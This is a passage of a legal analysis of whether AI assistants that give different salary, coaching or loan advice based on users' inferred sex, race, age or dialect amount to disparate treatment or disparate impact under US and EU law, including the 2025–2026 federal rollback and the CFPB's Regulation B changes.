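Suppose the agency's own audit shows that its assistant recommends $6,000 less to women, and the agency leaves the assistant running. In constitutional cases, knowing about the gap isn't enough to prove intentional discrimination. In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave veterans priority for state jobs, although more than 98 percent of veterans in the state were men and the legislature knew it. The Court required proof that the state had acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women and not merely "in spite of" it. Courts have often used the same distinction in cases under civil rights statutes.

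The agency's position depends on what the audit found. If the assistant advises everyone to ask for 10 percent more than their last salary, the agency knows only that a neutral rule has a worse effect on women. Under Feeney, that knowledge would not establish disparate treatment. But if the audit changed only the user's sex and the recommended figure fell, the agency knows that sex itself is lowering the figure. If it continues anyway, it has arguably adopted a rule that women get lower recommendations, much as the department in Manhart required women to contribute more to their pensions. Regretting the rule would not be a defense, just as the department's good intentions were not.

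No court appears to have decided this point for a language model, and the agency would have reasonable answers. It might doubt the audit, particularly if another type of cue reversed the gap, or it might need several months to fix the problem without causing others. A correction that took account of race or sex could also create legal risk after Ricci v. DeStefano. A delay for those reasons is weaker evidence of intent than a decision to do nothing.

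It would therefore matter whether the agency had an easy fix. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor had removed bilingual Latino jurors, saying he doubted that they would accept the official translation of Spanish testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion suggested that jurors could instead tell the judge privately about any concerns with the translation. If a prosecutor still insisted on excluding Spanish speakers, a court could treat this as a sign that his stated reason was false. Similarly, if the agency could remove the gap by withholding users' names from the model, without making the advice worse, its refusal to do so would suggest that it was content with the gap.

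A rule that treats knowledge as intent also gives companies a reason not to run audits. A claimant might respond that deliberately avoiding an audit is itself suspicious, but it would be hard to prove that a company skipped one to avoid knowing the results. The incentive is weaker where claimants can sue for disparate impact, because the company can then be liable whether or not it knew.

### Is an internal guess a classification?

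An assistant may use a name or writing style to estimate internally who the user is before it answers. If the law treated that estimate as a classification by sex or race, discrimination claims based on names would be much stronger.

Researchers can look for such estimates inside a model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with an open chat model from the Llama 2 family in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. As a model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers that determine its reply. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, that could predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from those numbers. When the researchers changed the corresponding numbers, the model's answers changed too.

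A legal claim needs that second step because a probe can find information in a model that has no effect on the answer, just as a recruiter might notice an applicant's sex and ignore it. Changing the estimate and checking whether the answer changes is a but-for test inside the model. If Anna's expert switched only the internal estimate from "woman" to "man" and the figure rose by $6,000, it would be hard to argue that the model was reacting only to the letters in her name. But the study's four traits did not include race, its model is now old, and changing a model's internal numbers may have side effects. For a closed model, an outside expert would also need access that only the developer can give.

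The evidence for race is weaker. Tonneau and colleagues linked GPT-5.2's guesses about users' race to its salary figures, but they asked for the guesses separately, so the result doesn't show that the model guesses a user's race when it gives advice.

Bostock supports treating an internal guess as classification. The employers argued that they could reject gay applicants without knowing anyone's sex, by having applicants tick a box on a form if they were gay. The Court answered that an employer who rejects everyone who ticks a box for "either black or Catholic" has broken the law, even if he never learns which applicants are Black. So the agency's ignorance of Anna's sex is no defense if its system uses sex. But the employer in the Court's example set his rule intentionally, and the agency would say that it never set any rule about women.

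Hernandez supports a narrower view. The prosecutor said he struck the jurors because they had looked away and hesitated when he asked whether they could accept the interpreter's version. In the lead opinion, four justices accepted this reason as race-neutral. They reasoned that he had divided jurors by their behavior, and that each resulting group could include both Latinos and non-Latinos. His criterion might remove more Latinos, but in their view that alone did not make it racial. The Court upheld the conviction.

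Banks and colleagues rely on Hernandez to conclude that courts would probably not treat an AI system's recreation of race from other data as racial classification. Their example is a lender whose model predicts default from where applicants shop, which banks they use and where they live. Race affects all of these, so the model produces racial disparities without receiving race as an input.

Their conclusion is convincing for that lender, but less so for a model that changes its advice based on an identifiable estimate of the user's sex. The lender's model gives a white applicant with the same shopping habits and address the same score, whereas the other model gives a lower figure because it estimates that the user is a woman. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, so some men will also get lower figures. The model is still classifying by sex, just as a landlord who rejects everyone he believes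 to be Black is classifying by race, even if he misjudges a few applicants.

Hernandez is also a constitutional case about a prosecutor, and the decision depended heavily on whether the trial judge believed him. The lead opinion said that the best evidence would often be the lawyer's demeanor. A court can't observe a model's demeanor, so it would have to rely on tests and on testimony from people who may not know why the model gave a particular answer.

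### When does a proxy count?

Relying on a neutral factor isn't disparate treatment merely because the factor correlates with a protected characteristic. Justice O'Connor made this point most firmly in her separate opinion in Hernandez, quoted by Banks and colleagues, where she wrote that a reason for removing a juror was permissible "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" it was, unless it was based on race. The lead opinion was more cautious. It said that for some ethnic groups and in some communities, speaking a particular language might have to be treated as a surrogate for race, and that a policy of excluding every juror who speaks a given language could be a pretext for racial discrimination.

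A practical argument for the strict rule is that almost everything useful for salary advice, including occupation, location, years of experience and last salary, correlates with some protected characteristic. If correlation were enough for disparate treatment, an assistant could use hardly any of this information. Disparate treatment, which allows few defenses, would also cover the cases now handled under disparate impact law, where the question is whether a practice is justified.

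Using a neutral factor can be disparate treatment when someone uses it to target a protected group. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that wants to avoid customers of a certain ethnicity and selects by postal code instead. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), in which a company allegedly fired a 62-year-old employee shortly before he qualified for a pension. The Court held that a decision based on years of service is not necessarily based on age, because the two are distinct. But it added that an employer who used pension status as a stand-in for age would be discriminating by age.

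Facebook's former advertising categories are a less obvious example. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the company used algorithms to determine users' "ethnic affinity", a term she regards as a euphemism for race, and let advertisers exclude people on that basis. Facebook first defended the categories as a way to show people more relevant ads, then removed them for housing, credit and employment. Users didn't have to state their race, but advertisers who excluded a group did so deliberately. A staffing agency would be close to the first of the five versions if it sorted its users into similar inferred groups and told its assistant to vary salary advice between them.

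Language models mostly fall between these examples. Nobody chose career breaks as a proxy for sex, but the model may have learned to use them partly because they suggest a user's sex. A claimant could test the model with men and women who have the same career break. If both get the same reduction, the model is using the break itself, and the claim belongs under disparate impact. If only women get it, the case resembles Phillips, because the model is responding to sex and the break together.

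### European law does not require intent

European law makes several of these claims easier, because direct discrimination doesn't depend on what the defendant intended. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that the European Court of Human Rights defines direct discrimination as a difference in treatment between people in similar situations that is based on an identifiable characteristic. EU law uses a similar definition.

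In the British case James v. Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife of the same age did not. The council's rule didn't mention sex, and the council had wanted to help pensioners, not to favor women. The House of Lords still found direct discrimination, because the rule relied on a pension age that differed by sex, and the man would have swum for free if he had been a woman.

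*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to software. Most lawyers had treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination, because the software usually applies the same procedure to everyone. The paper argues that this focus is legally mistaken and undesirable, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination.

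A business can defend indirect discrimination by showing an objective justification. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that there is generally no such defense for direct discrimination. Age is the main exception. If Anna's case counted as direct discrimination, the agency couldn't defend itself by arguing that using her sex made its salary forecasts more accurate.

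Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a different definition of direct discrimination, under which someone treats a person adversely and regards the person's protected characteristic as a reason for doing so. An instruction to vary answers by race would clearly qualify. A difference in answers that nobody chose would qualify only if a model can regard something as a reason, or if a court attributes the model's reliance on sex to the company. Courts applying this definition would therefore face much of the American problem of deciding whose state of mind counts.

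There is little case law to settle the disagreement. *Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010*, an article on British employment law, argues that existing rules can deal with most discrimination by automated management, but notes that no court had yet addressed the issue directly. Under the approach in James, Anna would have a good claim if a memory note lowered her figure, and a reasonable one if her name did, as long as the evidence showed that the name had this effect because it indicated her sex. A user who received less because of dialect would usually have to rely on indirect discrimination, and the agency could try to justify the gap.

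## When is a tailored answer disparate impact, and where does that claim survive?

A tailored answer can be disparate impact when an assistant applies a neutral practice to everyone, the practice gives a protected group worse answers, and the company can't justify it. The doctrine doesn't require intent, so it suits gaps that nobody chose, such as OLMo 2's dialect gap. Federal agencies have largely abandoned these claims since April 2025, but private plaintiffs can still bring them under the main employment and housing statutes, and some states allow them more widely.

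### From Griggs to a three-step test

Disparate impact doctrine comes from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for all but its lowest-paid jobs. In 1960, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The lower courts found no discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court still ruled for the Black workers, because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well. It held that good intentions don't excuse procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for a minority group.

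Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989) made such claims harder. Most of the unskilled workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite, and most of those in the better jobs were white. The Court held that these figures weren't enough and that the workers had to identify the specific hiring practice responsible. It also made them prove that the practice lacked a business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and moved the burden of proving justification to the employer. A claim now has three steps:

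1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims. The plaintiff argued that a state agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court warned that a statistical disparity alone can't establish liability. A plaintiff must meet a "robust causality requirement", and defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies. Applying these limits in 2016,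 the trial court ruled against the plaintiff because it hadn't identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

### A worked example

Suppose Anna's staffing agency offers free coaching for management jobs. Its assistant recommends the coaching to users who ask about promotion, unless their work history includes a break of more than a year. Men and women with the same history get the same answer. The agency reviews 400 conversations and finds these invented results:

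| Group | Users who asked | Users who got the recommendation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Women | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The women's rate divided by the men's is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The assistant's ratio is just below that threshold, and six more recommendations to women would have raised it to 0.80.

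With so few conversations, the gap might be chance. The usual check divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √[0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)] ≈ 3.0

Here 0.525 is the rate for all 400 users. Courts often look for a z of at least two or three. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000. If the agency had reviewed just 40 men and 40 women and found the same rates, z would be about 1.3. The ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

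When an assistant has many users, almost any difference between groups is statistically significant. With 100,000 users in each group, a gap between 60 and 59 percent gives a z of about 4.6, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.98. A court would therefore also have to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts the users who get a recommendation or those who don't. If the assistant recommended coaching to 90 percent of men and 80 percent of women, the ratio would be 0.89 and would satisfy the guideline. But women would be twice as likely as men not to get the recommendation (20 percent against 10 percent).

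### What is the practice?

In the example, the challenged practice is the rule about career breaks. Real assistants rarely follow a written rule like that, so a plaintiff might instead challenge the deployer's instructions or its decision to give the model users' work histories. A plaintiff might also challenge the model itself, if a court accepts a practice that broad.

The 1991 Act helps somewhat by letting a plaintiff treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if she shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. A language model could plausibly qualify, since even its developer would struggle to isolate the part that reacts to a career break. The agency could reply that an expert can separate the instructions, the memory and the model by changing one at a time. The provision also applies only to employment.

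A single answer probably isn't a practice. In Inclusive Communities, the Court doubted that a developer's decision about where to put a single building would count as a policy. The settings that shape every user's answer look much more like a policy.

The agency would also argue that it didn't cause women's career breaks, and Inclusive Communities protects defendants from liability for disparities they didn't create. But Duke Power hadn't created North Carolina's unequal schools either. It was liable because it made the diploma a condition of employment when the jobs didn't require one. The agency's assistant similarly turns a difference in work histories into a difference in advice. The agency would have a better defense if women received less coaching because fewer of them asked about promotion.

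### Is advice a benefit that a court can count?

The women in the example could still have a claim even though they lost only a suggestion, not access to jobs as Duke Power's workers did. The Title VII provision applied in Griggs covers employers' practices that "tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which is broader than refusing to hire them. A court would have to decide whether the differently worded provision on employment agencies is as broad. The claim would be much stronger with evidence that the recommendation affects who gets coaching. If men and women signed up for coaching at equal rates whatever the assistant told them, the difference in advice would have had little effect.

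A court can compare how often an assistant answers yes to a yes-or-no question for different groups, or the average salary it suggests to them. It would struggle to compare how vague or cool the answers are unless someone first defined what a good answer must contain.

The court must also know which answer is better. Free coaching is a benefit, but advice to see a doctor helps only people who need one. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another are ill, and a health assistant sends exactly those people to a doctor. Every answer is correct, but the ratio of the two referral rates is still 0.75. Making the rates equal would mean sending healthy people to the doctor or telling sick people to stay at home. A better measure would be the share of sick people in each group whom the assistant fails to send.

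Banks and colleagues expect this conflict to become common. A model that selects members of each group at equal rates usually can't also have equal error rates across groups, and the doctrine gives little guidance on which disparity matters. They add that removing arbitrary barriers in the civil rights era often made decisions both fairer and more accurate. With AI, greater accuracy may not bring greater fairness, because a model that gets better at prediction may also get better at detecting existing inequalities.

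### Is another model or prompt an alternative?

The agency might justify its rule by arguing that coaching works best for people with recent experience. Suppose its records of past clients support this. Anna's lawyers propose that the assistant count only breaks within the last five years. In a test, the new instruction produces recommendations for 58 percent of men and 54 percent of women, a ratio of 0.93, and clients win promotions as often as before. If the agency refuses to adopt the new instruction, Anna has a strong case.

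Alternatives are easier to test for an assistant than for a hiring exam, because the agency can run the same questions through another prompt or model in a few hours. In Zollo and colleagues' résumé experiment, switching models alone reduced the gap in interview rates. But a deployer can't usually retrain a model it licenses from another company, so a court might not treat retraining as an available alternative. A new prompt can also narrow the gap for one group, such as women, while widening it for another, such as older users. Anna can't propose a better version of instructions she has never seen, so she would probably need the agency's records first.

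### The federal retreat

President Trump began the retreat with Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025. The order set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to Banks and colleagues, the order also directed them to reconsider pending cases and existing settlements that relied on the doctrine.

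In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Private plaintiffs haven't been able to sue for disparate impact under Title VI since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), so only agencies could still enforce the rule. If a victim-support service funded by the department ran an assistant that gave worse answers to speakers of a particular dialect, the department could no longer challenge the disparity under those regulations.

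The Supreme Court made the next change in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on April 29, 2026. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after a federal judge held that a map without one probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The Court struck down the new map by six votes to three and held that Section 2 creates liability only when the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Congress had amended the section in 1982 so that plaintiffs could win by showing discriminatory results.

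Six weeks later, the Justice Department applied similar reasoning to employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the EEOC, concludes that the agency's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. It keeps disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and proposes three limits:

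- An employer needs to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that ordinary requirements are job-related.
- The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, taking cost into account.

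The staffing agency would almost certainly win under these limits. It could say that recent experience plausibly matters to a manager's career, without producing any client records. It could also reject Anna's alternative if people could reasonably dispute its cost or effectiveness.

The limit on causation largely restates existing law, and the one on alternatives has support in Wards Cove. The weak version of business necessity is harder to defend, because the 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" necessity. A presumption in the employer's favor shifts much of that burden back to the worker, which Congress had rejected. The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that Griggs involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and then introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. That may well be true, but the Court's decision didn't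 depend on it.

On August 7, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact claims. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* goes further than the executive order required, because the FTC now holds that Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't cover discrimination at all, even when it is intentional, partly because the section doesn't list protected traits. Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy, so it was one of the few federal laws that might have covered a general-purpose assistant. Under earlier leadership, the FTC had used it in 2022 and 2024 to accuse car dealers of unfair discrimination, but the dealers settled, so no court ruled on the theory. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already dropped disparate impact from its credit rules in April, and HUD has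 proposed a similar change for housing.

### What binds courts

| Measure | Main effect | Does it bind courts? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 (April 2025) | Agencies stop giving priority to disparate impact | No |
| Title VI rule (December 2025) | The Justice Department's funding regulations no longer cover disparate impact | It repeals the regulation, but private plaintiffs already couldn't sue under it |
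| Callais (April 2026) | Voting claims need a strong inference of intent | Yes, in cases under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act |
| Title VII opinion (June 2026) | The EEOC must revise its reading of the law | No |
| FTC policy statement (August 2026) | The FTC stops bringing these claims | No |

The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Griggs and the 1991 Act still govern employment cases, and Inclusive Communities still governs housing cases. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in Smith v. City of Jackson (2005). That could matter to older users, because Kearney and colleagues found that two models recommended lower starting salaries to them.

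Callais is the greater long-run threat to disparate impact claims. As Banks and colleagues note, it doesn't by its terms affect Title VII or the Fair Housing Act. Part of its reasoning concerns Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which protects voting rights. That part doesn't carry over easily to Title VII, because Congress relied on its power over interstate commerce to apply Title VII to private employers. The equal protection argument might carry over, however. On June 2, in an order about Alabama's voting districts, a majority of the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues think the Court could strike down other disparate impact laws on that basis, or reinterpret them to require intent, as it did in Callais.

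For now, a worker can still sue under Title VII. She must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can go to court even if the agency declines to pursue it. Paying for the case is harder. She needs to hire experts and obtain data that a federal investigator might once have gathered. For disparate impact, Title VII allows her to seek back pay or a court order, but not compensatory or punitive damages, and a woman who missed a coaching recommendation may not be able to show that she lost any pay. Few lawyers would take such a case for one client, so a class action or a suit by an advocacy group is more likely.

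### State law and attempts to override it

New Jersey offers one of the broader state claims. Regulations that took effect there in December 2025 set out a disparate impact test for employment, housing, credit, contracts and public accommodations. A user of a general-purpose assistant could try to bring a public accommodations claim, though she would have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a public accommodation. D.C. law also allows disparate impact claims, as in the Equal Rights Center's case against Meta.

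California's protection depends much more on who runs the assistant. Its employment and housing laws allow disparate impact claims, and regulations in force since October 2025 apply the employment law to automated decision systems. But claims under the Unruh Act, which covers businesses generally, require proof of intentional discrimination, except in some disability cases. Anna could therefore bring a disparate impact claim over an employer's hiring assistant in California, but probably not over ChatGPT. By contrast, under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent to discriminate.

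Colorado had planned to go furthest, since the 2024 AI law that xAI challenged would have covered disparate impact. Its replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC says it also drops the requirement that deployers run risk management programs. The new law mostly requires notice. Companies must tell people when automated technology influences an important decision about them and explain its role if the outcome is adverse. People can also correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision.

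Colorado's attorney general will enforce these rules, but before 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The state's older anti-discrimination act still applies to AI, and the new law might help people who sue under that act. The Colorado General Assembly's text, as amended on May 6, requires companies to keep records such as version identifiers for at least three years, and those records could show which system produced a disparity. But because of the new law's exemption for chat tools, most users of general-purpose assistants would not get this help.

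The federal government is also trying to weaken state protections. Executive Order 14281 told officials to look for ways to override state disparate impact laws. A second order, in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's by name. The department then moved to join xAI's suit. An executive order alone can't cancel a state statute. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The FTC's policy statement expressly leaves state and local laws in place.

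### The dispute over the doctrine

Critics argue that disparate impact law causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. According to the FTC, a business can reliably protect itself only by balancing its results by race, a concern that Justice Scalia also raised in Ricci v. DeStefano. The agency adds that nearly every practice affects groups differently, so officials can choose almost any business to accuse. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who has not had to pay the $10,000 she promised to the favorite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group.

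Heriot's point is stronger for assistants than for most businesses because one sentence in a prompt can shift millions of answers, and some group will nearly always do slightly worse. Providers also rarely know their users' race. Investigators without such records often estimate race from surnames and addresses, a method the FTC criticizes for high error rates among minorities. A company could therefore be accused of disparate impact over a tiny gap between groups whose membership was only estimated.

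But a statistical gap is only the first step in a case. If courts ignore trivial differences, require plaintiffs to identify the specific practice responsible, and accept well-supported justifications, most of these gaps won't lead to liability. The pressure to use quotas may also be weaker for an assistant. The staffing agency can fix its coaching rule by changing one instruction for everyone, without denying any man a promotion. The Office of Legal Counsel would still object if the staffing agency's purpose was to change the racial balance of its results, because it regards even neutral changes made for that purpose as intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

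The FTC also argues that disparate impact doctrine is unnecessary because judges are good at recognizing false excuses for intentional discrimination. That argument works for a manager who hides a motive, but a model may produce a large and pointless disparity without anyone intending to discriminate. Banks and colleagues regard disparate impact as the main legal framework for such cases. Without it, a company that learned of the disparity could often lawfully ignore it, even if a better prompt would remove it with no downside.

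### European indirect discrimination

EU law has a similar claim, called indirect discrimination, that puts a heavier burden on the business. It applies when a neutral criterion or practice would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the business shows that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A means isn't necessary if something less harmful would work as well. The business must therefore address alternatives in its defense, whereas an American plaintiff has to prove that one exists.

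The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the test to a consumer service in CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (2015). To prevent tampering, it said, an electricity company had placed its meters six to seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at about 1.7 meters elsewhere. The Court left the final decision to a Bulgarian tribunal but indicated that the practice was at least indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. Everyone in the district had electricity, so the complaint was about worse service rather than a refusal to serve. A Black user in Europe who got less useful answers because of her dialect could make a comparable complaint, and the provider would have to explain why dialect should affect the answer.

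## What may a lender's assistant say differently to different borrowers?

A lender's assistant may give two borrowers different answers because their incomes, debts or plans differ, but generally not because of their race, sex or another trait that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects. The main exception is age, which a lender may use in a statistically sound scoring system as long as being older doesn't count against an elderly applicant. Outside such a system, the lender may consider age only where it bears on creditworthiness. A chat assistant probably isn't a scoring system, so it could ask a 63-year-old about retirement income but couldn't suggest smaller loans to everyone over 60.

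Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally. But in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main federal credit regulation, removed liability for unintended gaps between groups. It also narrowed the rule limiting what lenders may say to people who haven't applied yet, the group most likely to ask a chatbot about loans.

### Who counts as an applicant, and who as a creditor

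ECOA forbids creditors from discriminating against applicants in "any aspect of a credit transaction". CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* (Regulation B), which implements the act, lists applications, standards of creditworthiness, denials, servicing and collection among these aspects, for both business and consumer credit. Its definition of "applicant" includes people who already have credit from the lender. A bank could therefore break the law if its assistant offered a payment plan to men who fall behind on a loan but not to women.

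ECOA less clearly covers people who are still shopping for a loan, because it defines an applicant as a person who applies. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the first version of Regulation B, partly closed this gap in 1975 by banning statements that discourage people from applying. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the text of the new rule, explains that without the ban, a lender could post a sign offering credit only to people under 65 and arguably not be liable to those who read it and left without applying. In CFPB v. Townstone Financial (2024), a federal appeals court held that the ban is consistent with ECOA.

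ECOA's definition of a creditor covers businesses that regularly arrange credit as well as those that lend. For the rules on discrimination and discouragement, Regulation B also includes anyone who routinely sends current or potential applicants to lenders as part of their business. Its official commentary mentions real estate brokers, car dealers and home builders. A car dealer who sends white customers to a bank and Black customers to a high-cost lender has already affected what they will pay for credit before any lender sees an application. The April 2026 rule did not change this definition.

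An assistant on a loan comparison site fits the definition well, because the site's business is matching users with lenders. A general-purpose assistant is a harder case. If Anna asks ChatGPT where to borrow $20,000 and it names three lenders, OpenAI could argue that it has done no more than a magazine that reviews loans. Anna could reply that a magazine prints the same list for every reader, while the assistant picks lenders for her and does the same for many other people every day. Her argument would be stronger if the lenders paid for each referral, or if the assistant could submit the application. No court appears to have decided the question.

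The provider could also argue that naming a lender isn't "arranging" credit, and that Regulation B therefore covers more than ECOA allows. Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

### What the CFPB changed

The CFPB issued its rule on April 22, 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on July 21.

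The largest change removes the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact. The new text states that the test doesn't apply under ECOA.

Disparate treatment remains unlawful, including when a lender deliberately uses a proxy for a protected characteristic. The new commentary covers neutral criteria that function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A bank would break the law if it told its assistant to suggest smaller loans in certain zip codes to avoid Black borrowers. If the model had picked up the same pattern from its training data, the bank would probably not be liable on the CFPB's reading. But if the bank discovered the pattern and decided to keep it, it could arguably have "applied" the proxy with the required intent.

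The CFPB also rewrote the discouragement rule. Lenders used to be liable for statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying. Now a lender is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that its statement would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. The CFPB summarizes this as a focus on "statements of intent to discriminate", but the text is somewhat broader. Some industry groups asked the CFPB to limit liability to lenders that actually knew how people would understand their statements, and it refused.

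The new rule covers only words and images. The CFPB deleted a reference to "acts or practices" from the commentary so that decisions about where to open branches or advertise would no longer count as discouragement. It also added that encouraging one group can't count as discouraging people who weren't the intended recipients. The CFPB had targeted advertising in mind, but the provision also affects chatbots, because a chat reply normally has one intended recipient. If a bank's assistant invites Daniel to apply for its cheapest loan and gives Anna a bare list, the invitation to Daniel can't count as discouraging Anna.

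Some of the CFPB's examples could also apply to assistants. Interview scripts that discourage applications on a prohibited basis are still unlawful, and a bank's hidden instructions to its assistant are arguably a kind of script. The CFPB expressly allows encouraging people to improve their financial literacy, but that example covers only discouragement. If an assistant recommended a budgeting course to Black users and a loan to white users with the same finances, the difference could still be disparate treatment.

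Finally, the rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which ECOA allows lenders to reserve for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. A for-profit bank could once run a loan program for Black business owners and have its assistant mention the program to them. The new rule forbids for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. To use another protected trait, such as age, they need evidence for each borrower that the trait would keep that person from getting the credit without the program. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this practically eliminates such programs. The new limits don't apply to programs run by nonprofits or authorized by law.

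### A smaller loan for a different name

Suppose two bakery owners, Emily and Lakisha, ask a bank's chatbot how much they could borrow for a new oven and which loans would suit them. Their profits, debts and credit scores are identical. The chatbot suggests $20,000 to Emily and describes four loans, but suggests $15,000 to Lakisha and describes two. Suppose also that an audit with many names finds the same gap between White-associated and Black-associated names.

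Nothing about the borrowers' finances explains the different advice, though a smaller loan can be a good idea. If the oven costs $20,000, Lakisha might put the remaining $5,000 on a credit card. If she carried the whole $5,000 for a year at 24 percent interest instead of 10 percent, she would pay about $700 more.

Her claim under ECOA depends on why the chatbot gave her the lower figure:

| What lowers the figure | Before July 21, 2026 | Under the new rule |
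|---|---|---|
| An instruction to suggest less to Black customers | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| An instruction to suggest less in certain zip codes, in order to avoid Black customers | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The model's reaction to her name, which nobody intended | Disputed as disparate treatment, with disparate impact as a second claim | Disputed as disparate treatment only |
| A neutral limit for young businesses that mostly affects Black owners | Possibly unlawful, unless the bank could justify the limit | Lawful |

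The rule matters a great deal if Lakisha's name changed the model's answer and nobody intended it to. Before July, her lawyers could have argued that the bank's decision to give the model customers' names was a neutral practice with a disparate impact. Now she must prove intent. Even the old claim had a weakness, because Regulation B tied the effects test to a lender's "determination of creditworthiness", and a chatbot's suggestion comes before any formal decision.

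If Lakisha counts as an applicant, leaving the two loans out of her answer because of her race is disparate treatment. If she has only asked a question, she may have to rely on the discouragement rule. Before July, she could have argued that withholding the loans was a practice that discouraged her from applying. Now she has to point to a statement, and an omission isn't one. The suggestion of $15,000 is a statement, but a reasonable person in her position wouldn't connect it with her race, since she can't see Emily's answer.

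This kind of harm also leaves little trace. Lenders must still notify applicants they turn down, but no lender turned Lakisha down, so she would get no notice. One commenter on the rule similarly noted that federal mortgage data record the applications lenders deny but not the people who never apply.

Lakisha might do better under state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination statutes, and says some states allow disparate impact claims. If she were asking about a mortgage, she could also use the Fair Housing Act, which still covers disparate impact.

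### Does ECOA itself require intent?

The CFPB can rewrite its regulation but not the statute, so a borrower can still ask a court to hold that ECOA covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supports the CFPB's reading in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability*, an opinion written for the Federal Trade Commission and dated June 12, 2026. The office relies on *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Court looked for language about an action's consequences and not just the actor's mindset. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids creditors to "discriminate against" applicants "on the basis of" protected traits.

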